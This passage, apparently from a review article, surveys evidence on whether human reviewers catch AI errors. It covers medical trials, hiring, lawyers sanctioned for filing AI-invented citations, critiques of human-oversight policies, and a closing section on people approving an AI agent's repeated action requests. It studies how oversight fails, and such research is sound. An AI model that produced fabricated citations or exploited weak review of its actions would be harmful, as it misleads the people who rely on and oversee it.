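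*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) is a pilot study with only six participants. Half the chatbot's answers were wrong, and each answer came with a link that either supported it or led to an unrelated page. When people opened the link, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting link and 16% of those with an unrelated one. These results do not show whether checking made people more accurate, because the study does not report right and wrong answers separately, and some of the answers people rejected over an irrelevant link may have been right.

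The figures are also hard to reconcile. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that people who left the link closed accepted about 62% of answers with a matching link and 99% of those with an unrelated one. The link was behind a button, so the two kinds of answer should have looked the same to them. The study was also far too small, with 60 judgements in each condition. Detecting a difference like the six points between Kim's explained answers with and without sources would take roughly 700 per condition.

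The closest study to a later replication of Kim's experiment is about data analysis. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One group saw only the statements. A second also saw the computer code behind them and its output. A third saw a panel that set out the steps of the analysis and marked any error in red.

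| | Right statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel with errors marked | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The panel had by far the largest effect, but it showed people where the mistakes were. A system that could reliably find mistakes could also correct them before anybody saw them. The group with the code is a better test of whether people can use evidence on their own, because nothing marked the mistakes for them. Only three of the 30 described themselves as advanced or expert programmers, yet the group told right statements from wrong ones much better than people who saw only the statements. On average, however, they were undecided about the wrong ones. Like Nahar and colleagues, Law and colleagues recorded only ratings.

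Blanchard and colleagues' June 2026 review lists no direct replication of Kim's experiment, and a search of later work found none. The search also found no larger experiment that varies both the truth of the answer and the quality of the links. So nobody seems to have measured how often people accept a wrong answer when the linked page repeats the same mistake, as could happen when a doctor checks a dose against an outdated guideline.

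## Does a person with the final say catch the AI's errors?

A person with the final say catches some of an AI's errors, but often overturns enough correct advice to cancel out the benefit. On average, people decide better with an AI's help than without it, but the combination does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, notes that keeping a human in the loop depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

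### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results largely describe this arrangement.

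The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. If the AI alone gets 73% of cases right and people alone get 55%, for example, the second comparison is with the AI's 73%.

This test is demanding because it assumes that somebody knows in advance which of the two is better, and a hospital may never have measured that. Picking the higher of two scores also slightly overstates the better one's performance, since part of its lead may be luck. But it is the right test for a safeguard, which should at least do better than accepting everything the AI recommends.

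When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Combinations also did worse when people chose between fixed options than when they created something, such as a text or an image. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

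Most of these studies tested older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first one. People with an AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. That shortfall is larger than the one from 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so people have not necessarily become worse at using AI.

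Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include a measurement of the AI alone. The others can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people improved on the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably misses the newest models.

### Fake hotel reviews and birds

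In one of the experiments in the first analysis, Cabrera and colleagues gave people several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and another was to classify pictures of birds. The first three rows of the table show how often each party was right.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
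| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where only one of the two would be right alone (estimate) | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those cases that people with the AI got right (estimate) | 60% | 86% |
| Share they would get right by always siding with the better party (estimate) | 69% | 61% |

The estimates assume that people and the AI made mistakes independently. They also assume that the final answer was right whenever both would have been right alone, and wrong whenever both would have been wrong alone.

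With hotel reviews, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. With birds, they did far better than if they had always trusted themselves, so they must have had some idea of when they were right. To reach 90% accuracy, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they kept all its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. That seems plausible here, because people who recognise a bird can usually tell that they do, while people reading a well-written fake review have no similar sense of whether they are right.

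### Doctors who get wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for a trial of how wrong advice affects doctors in *Trust or Verify?*, and the results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources, but did not have to. Half of the doctors got sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

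Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Doctors given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some wrong advice.

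The doctors did worse with wrong advice than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

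However, the trial compares wrong advice with right advice. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap exists because sound advice helped the first group. If doctors working alone would have got 62% of the altered cases right, the wrong advice did them no harm. If they would have got 80%, it did a lot. The abstract attributes the whole gap to automation bias, which is more than this design can show. Nor can the trial show whether the training helped, since everybody had it. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested whether warning signals help.)

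*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes the missing comparison. In this study, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI. The cases were deliberately difficult. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the others, it still produced suggestions, but the doctor did not see them.

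When the AI assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who didn't see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8%. The doctors would apparently have made more than two thirds of these mistakes anyway, so counting every agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate the harm. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

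Overall, the assistant helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was right in 57% with it and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers did not let the doctors look anything up, with or without the assistant. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

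Experience seems to give doctors some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When that rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

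### Doctors who reject good advice, or never get it

Doctors are often willing to change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US doctors watched an actor play a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The doctors answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they read GPT-4's advice or asked it their own questions, and could then revise their answer.

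Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Many of the gains came from the first question, which asked what to do with the patient. Only 12% of doctors initially gave the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days.

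The prepared advice on that question was right, so this result shows that doctors accept good advice but is weak evidence of whether they would reject bad advice. When the researchers tried the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed most doctors' own mistake. The study also used only one case, and it had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

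Relying too little on an AI can also lead to worse decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors would have done much better by copying its answers.

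But the doctors may never have seen those answers. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own, and a fifth of the doctors with access to GPT-4 had never used such a tool. The 16-point shortfall therefore combines two problems, rejecting good answers and failing to get them, which need different remedies.

Doctors trained to use language models gained more. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, doctors who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who could not. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors scored 73.3% even though half of the AI advice they received was wrong, far above the score of the doctors without a model in the other trial. This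 suggests that AI advice with many errors can be better than none, but the two trials had different doctors and perhaps different cases.

Results like these have led some people to question whether doctors should review AI advice at all. An essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently beats doctors alone, it also beats doctors who use AI. This may already be true on written cases, but "AI alone" still relies on a good deal of human work there, because somebody had to examine each patient, decide what was relevant and write it down before the AI could answer. In the chest pain study, GPT-4 received a written description of an abnormality that some doctors missed when they looked at the heart trace.

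### Screening 106,000 women

Some of the best evidence that AI can help doctors comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared two ways of reading mammograms (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software estimated the risk of cancer, then two radiologists read each high-risk mammogram and one read each of the rest. These radiologists could also see the software's findings.

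Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The remaining cancers appeared between screenings. In both groups, 1.5% of healthy women got a false alarm. According to Sánchez, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Before the next screening, another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be chance. Even if the number of later cancers had not changed, the share of cancers found at screening would have risen to about 78%. So roughly two thirds of the improvement in that share comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer appear later. Some of the additional cancers found with AI might never have harmed the women. The trial did not measure how often that happened, or whether fewer women died.

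The trial also did not test the software alone or count how often radiologists corrected it. The software changed what the radiologists saw and which mammograms got a second reader, so its benefit may have come mainly from directing attention to the right places. The trial is good evidence for using the software this way, but it doesn't show how well radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

A trial of colonoscopy had a similar result. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. According to Sánchez, the gain was mainly in small adenomas. If the software marks a harmless fold, the doctor can dismiss it within seconds, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look at a growth the software overlooks. Her final say therefore protects patients better from the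 software's false alarms than from the growths it misses.

### Does oversight make hiring fairer?

Discrimination is particularly hard to catch one decision at a time. If software marks every woman down slightly, each recommendation can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

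A study of real recruiters is more encouraging, though less so than it first appears. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 job vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could examine this list before searching the database themselves, or skip it.

Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men. A ratio below 1 means that recruiters contacted a smaller share of the women. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters didn't use the software's list and 0.85 when they did. It would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top candidates.

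When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the candidates they chose from it and 0.88 for those they then found themselves. So they made the software's selection more balanced, but their own searches improved the overall result more. Kaya and Bogers think seeing the list first may have improved these searches.

The kind of vacancy could also explain the difference, because recruiters chose when to use the list. The software's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list, and the published averages imply roughly 0.68 for those where they skipped it. So the top candidates for the second group seem to have skewed slightly more towards men from the start, which could account for most of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

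It is also unclear whether the recruiters were correcting for discrimination. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters, who may value different things in a CV than the software does. And a more balanced list is not necessarily more accurate. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired, so the study cannot show whether recruiters contacted the best candidates.

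### What does the reviewer know that the AI does not?

People cannot easily correct an AI on a subject they know little about, even with plenty of time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

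In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by accepting the chatbot's original answers. Some participants first read arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

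In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, or some 16 hours per person in total. Most earned at least $840. The freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. The last 39 participants also got $15 for almost every right answer, but were still right no more than about 75% of the time.

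Researching the questions made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Some questions may also have been too hard for an amateur to answer in 20 minutes, since the researchers had worded them so that searching for the question itself wouldn't turn up the answer.

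An earlier experiment by other researchers had a more encouraging result, with people using a chatbot doing better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were right less often. They suspect that successful participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't involve finding mistakes in the chatbot's reasoning, and it becomes less useful as chatbots can correctly answer more of the questions that people can answer themselves.

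A doctor can have evidence about her patient that the AI lacks, however good the AI is at medicine. If the patient winces when she presses on his left side and she has not typed this in, she can use that evidence to reject a diagnosis that would be reasonable for the case as written.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the AI's answers were wrong. At work, errors may be much rarer, and a person who has seen 99 right answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Kaya and Bogers cite Dell'Acqua's study of "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

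This can cancel out much of the benefit of a better AI. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and its reviewer corrects half of the errors, leaving 10% of decisions wrong. The company then installs an AI that is wrong only 10% of the time, and the reviewer, who now pays less attention, corrects a tenth of its errors. That leaves 9% wrong. The AI makes half as many mistakes, but the final decisions are hardly any better. (The example assumes that she never overturns a right answer.)

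Rare errors also give reviewers little to learn from. In the Swedish trial, about one woman in 650 in the AI group had a cancer that appeared between screenings. Radiologists could learn of such a cancer only after it appeared, possibly more than a year after the screening.

People may make better judgements with an AI if they find out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people judged 30 cases in one session without practice and never got this feedback. Only ten papers included a condition with it. In those conditions, people working with an AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Without feedback, they did 0.17 worse, but the difference between the two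 conditions could be due to chance.

The pattern was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. With feedback, the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30, and without feedback they fell 0.31 short. A person who sees how often convincing explanations turn out to be wrong can learn to discount them. But the figure with feedback rests on only 24 results, and no study directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. If feedback does help, these experiments underestimate how well people do when they use one system for years and regularly learn whether it was right. They may overestimate how well people do when they seldom see an error and never hear about the ones they missed.

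### Judging before seeing the advice

A doctor who reaches her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can notice when the two differ, and look again. If she sees the AI's first, she may never find out what she would have thought. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This worked better than conventional reading. The AI could draw attention to a cancer that both radiologists had missed, without first influencing them to ignore one they would have seen. Unlike the arrangement in the trial by Gommers and colleagues, this one does not save the second reader's time.

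Yet answering first does not guarantee a good final judgement. The participants in Recchia's experiments also gave their own answer first, but their final answers were slightly less accurate than the AI's. They lacked knowledge of the subject, which determines how useful a person's disagreement with the AI is.

Suppose an AI is right on 75% of questions with two possible answers, and a person who is right on 80% answers them independently. When they disagree, the AI is wrong 57% of the time. When they agree, it is wrong only 8% of the time, so she can concentrate on checking the disagreements. If she is guessing, the AI is wrong 25% of the time whether they agree or not, so the disagreements don't help her find its errors.

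## What happens at work, where reviewers are busy and answerable?

Most participants in the experiments had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. Lawyers have far more to lose, and their work has long included both safeguards. A court filing cites the laws and earlier decisions behind its arguments, and a lawyer signs it. The opposing side has good reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can punish the lawyer for them. Even so, courts have found hundreds of filings in which lawyers relied on material that an AI system had invented.

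### Invented cases above a real signature

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers submitted court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, inform their client, and write to every judge falsely named as an author of the opinions. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings.

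Judge Castel also punished the lawyers for what they did after others questioned the citations. According to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the truth came out only when the lawyers faced sanctions. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, based on their "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court.

Later courts have applied the same duty to newer tools. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes an April 2026 appeal in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers. The court warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool. A month later, a judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's filing that misrepresented earlier rulings or did not appear in them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk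 had already caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. He had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course.

In that case somebody checked and found errors, but the lawyer left the correction to the system that had made them. Other lawyers have corrected only what the court could see. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations did not exist, removed the quotation marks, and left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the fake cases were removed from the filing, but the statements of law they had supposedly supported remained. The court called this a coverup, and the sanctions and costs came to about $110,000.

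Some penalties are heavier than fines. The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* reports that a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 after filing an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer kept submitting false citations despite several warnings, so the judge entered judgment against his client, which probably had no means of checking the citations.

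Courts are more lenient towards lawyers who admit their errors. In two of the 2026 appeals that Vaquill describes, the judges wrote that more openness might have reduced the penalty. The court in one of them, *Lnu v. Blanche*, told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponent immediately. A judge who learns of a fake case early can disregard it, so candour limits the damage, although it comes too late to prevent the error.

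### More than 2,000 cases, but out of how many?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of such cases worldwide. It held 149 in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

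The 2,184 entries in *AI Hallucination Cases* are decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody, not always a lawyer, had relied on invented material, whether or not it imposed a penalty. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Charlotin also warns that the database does not track all fake citations in court filings.

The count depends on how many people write filings with AI, how often those filings contain invented material, and how often a court notices and Charlotin hears about it. Nobody knows any of the three. In the hypothetical example below, the count grows tenfold while the error rate halves.

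| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of these that reach the database | 5% | 10% |
| Cases in the database | 100 | 1,000 |

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, since better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but judges and opponents mostly check the filings in front of them and have little reason to reopen old ones. The count probably also favours invented cases, because it is harder to prove that a real case does not support an argument.

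UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal tools that search before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates describe the tools' answers before any lawyer has checked them, so they don't show how many mistakes lawyers catch. Few mistakes would reach a court if lawyers caught nearly all of them, but if lawyers caught hardly any, the 587 entries would be a tiny fraction of the total.

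To learn the rate, somebody would have to check a random sample of filings, including those that nobody had challenged. Sakai and colleagues did something similar for scientific papers. They searched about 17,000 papers from three conferences on language technology and found hallucinated citations in roughly 300, or 1.8%. That figure does not include citations of real papers that fail to support the claim.

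### Eighty citations and one evening

Checking that a case exists takes a minute or two, but reading it takes much longer. Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure makes the problem worse. One lawyer with forty years' experience, rushing to draft a motion over a weekend, asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases and did not check whether they existed.

Reviewers of scientific papers also complain most often about lack of time. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, surveyed 203 researchers who had reviewing experience and had published at one of two leading conferences in 2026. They asked what makes it hard to check whether citations support a paper's claims, and respondents could name several obstacles. Most (178, or 87.7%) named time constraints, 63.1% had difficulty finding the exact statement in the source, 43.3%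 mentioned unfamiliar subjects, and 40.4% could not always get access to the cited paper.

At one of these conferences, the average paper now cites more than 80 works, up from about 15 in the 1980s. At five minutes per citation, a reviewer would need nearly seven hours to check them all, not counting the time needed to assess the paper's own experiment.

The percentages are rough, because fewer than one in twenty of the invited researchers completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most. Lack of time is also an easy reason to give, and some of the 12 other reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed gave less flattering ones. One regarded checking the literature as mainly the author's job. Another said he would overlook weaknesses in a paper's account of earlier work if the paper was novel enough. Among the 188 survey respondents who consult reviewing guidelines,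 about half said the guidelines never mention checking citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Many reviewers might therefore not use extra time to check citations.

An author may assume that a reviewer will catch a bad reference, while the reviewer assumes that the author has read it. Something similar can happen outside science. The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a welfare compliance system and published the report in 2025. The report cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. Neither the firm nor the department caught these errors before publication, and a university researcher noticed them afterwards. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of generative AI. The recommendations did not change, so they may not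 have depended much on the references.

Heavier penalties would make people check only if they suspected that something might be wrong, and the Louisiana lawyer believed that Claude's output was accurate. Suppose another lawyer does have doubts about a brief, and checking it would take five hours of her time, which she values at $300 an hour. The check would cost her $1,500. The median sum recorded in the American entries involving lawyers is $3,000. On money alone, she would check only if she thought an unchecked brief had more than a 50% chance of leading to a penalty of that size. The harm to her reputation and her client lowers that threshold a great deal.

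Other people are more likely to check sources cited in court than those in a chatbot conversation. Unlike a scientific reviewer, an opponent in court gains from exposing a fake case and can sometimes recover the cost of finding it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

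### When the company's own chatbot is wrong

A lawyer has a professional duty to check what a chatbot tells her, but a customer generally does not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The answer linked to the page that set out the policy.

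As Blanchard and colleagues describe, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the right information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The customer was therefore not to blame for the error, even though a link could have exposed it. That seems fair, because people seldom open such links.

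This was a small claim, and other courts do not have to follow the decision, but it is consistent with the rulings against lawyers. Air Canada presented the chatbot's answer to a customer as its own information, much as the lawyers presented a chatbot's research to judges as their own, and both were held responsible for what they passed on. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not only on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong.

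### Ben Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Blame is harder to place when an organisation chooses a system and then tells an employee to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement.

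Green finds that all of these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and he argues that the evidence contradicts this. He cites laboratory studies of automation bias, as well as police in London, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges make the opposite mistake, often overruling an algorithm that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green adds that explanations do not make people better at using an algorithm's predictions, and that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

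Green continues that if people cannot provide the protection, a rule requiring them to do so makes a flawed system look safe and helps governments justify using it. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court considered software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to use the score in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green objects that there is no reason to show judges the score if it may not change any sentence, and that the court's worries still apply if it may.

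After a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had made a serious mistake, but the chief and the companies had decided that detectives would use such a system.

Green's second premise is the easiest to overstate. His own review mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The combined experiments in the previous section also showed that people usually decide better with an AI than without one, so a flawed system with a mediocre reviewer may still improve on what it replaces. The third step also depends on the claim that governments would reject or repair more systems if they could not point to a human reviewer. Green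 supports this political claim with examples but does not measure it. *Loomis* is good evidence for it, because the court made the judge's discretion a condition of using the software. But an agency that wanted to save money might have bought its system anyway.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what this person does. It recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it.

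Green would make governments answer that question before using a system. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without sufficient evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm, even with a human reviewer. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

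The agency would have to measure how often its staff correct wrong recommendations and how often they keep right ones. This would shift the burden of proof to the people who choose the system. The evidence might still mislead, because staff who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they would on a busy day six months later. The rule could also block a useful system, leaving officials to continue making worse decisions that nobody had tested.

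### What would a reviewer need?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take Green's criticism seriously but ask when oversight could work. In their account, a person reduces risk effectively if she meets four conditions. She must have the power to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs enough information to know that something is wrong and what would help. She needs self-control, which she may lose if she is exhausted or the job is too dull for anyone to stay alert. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent harm.

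Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, though they warn that legal responsibility may work differently. These conditions can be used to test Green's complaint about blame. If an official has ten seconds per case and no access to the file, she does not meet the information condition, so the moral responsibility lies with whoever designed her job. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than people who had such a choice. This suggests that overseers notice when these conditions are missing.

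In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn the first two conditions into more practical questions. They ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly, whether she is able to act, and whether any intervention would work in the time she has. They also want others to watch for problems that one reviewer cannot see, such as errors that show up only across many cases. Like Green, they warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and turns reviewers into scapegoats.

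The lawyers meet most of these conditions. A lawyer can delete any citation or refuse to file the brief, and the real cases are in databases she knows how to use. Some worked in a hurry, but nobody forced them to sign. They often lacked the intention to put accuracy first, particularly those who hid the problem afterwards. Green's claim that people cannot do the job therefore doesn't fit these lawyers. They could have checked the citations, and the courts had good reason to blame them.

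His worry about institutions fits better. The lawyer who only removed the quotation marks chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, which on paper is close to what a regulator might demand. The court spared the firm and made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself. Whether that was fair depends on things the policy does not show, such as how much time the firm gave its lawyers to read cases.

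Gaube and colleagues' questions also suggest that such a policy may leave a gap. If it only requires staff to confirm that every case exists, they will notice invented cases but not real ones that the AI has misdescribed.

But we cannot tell from the court cases how well the conditions work, because the database contains only failures. Thousands of lawyers in the same position may have caught the errors before filing. Sterz and colleagues also count a person's information as sufficient if she knows enough to achieve her goal, so when a well-prepared reviewer misses an error, they can always reply that she didn't know enough. Their conditions can guide the design of a job, but finding out whether a reviewer is effective still requires counting the errors she catches. Sterz and colleagues do not really disagree with Green on this, and Gaube and colleagues call for methods to evaluate whether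 oversight works.

### Approving an agent's fiftieth request

In the cases discussed so far, the person with the final say judges one finished recommendation. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may repeatedly ask for permission to delete a file, run a program or send a message. The person approves each action separately, often before she can see what the whole plan will lead to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes oversight much harder and gradually makes people worse at it.

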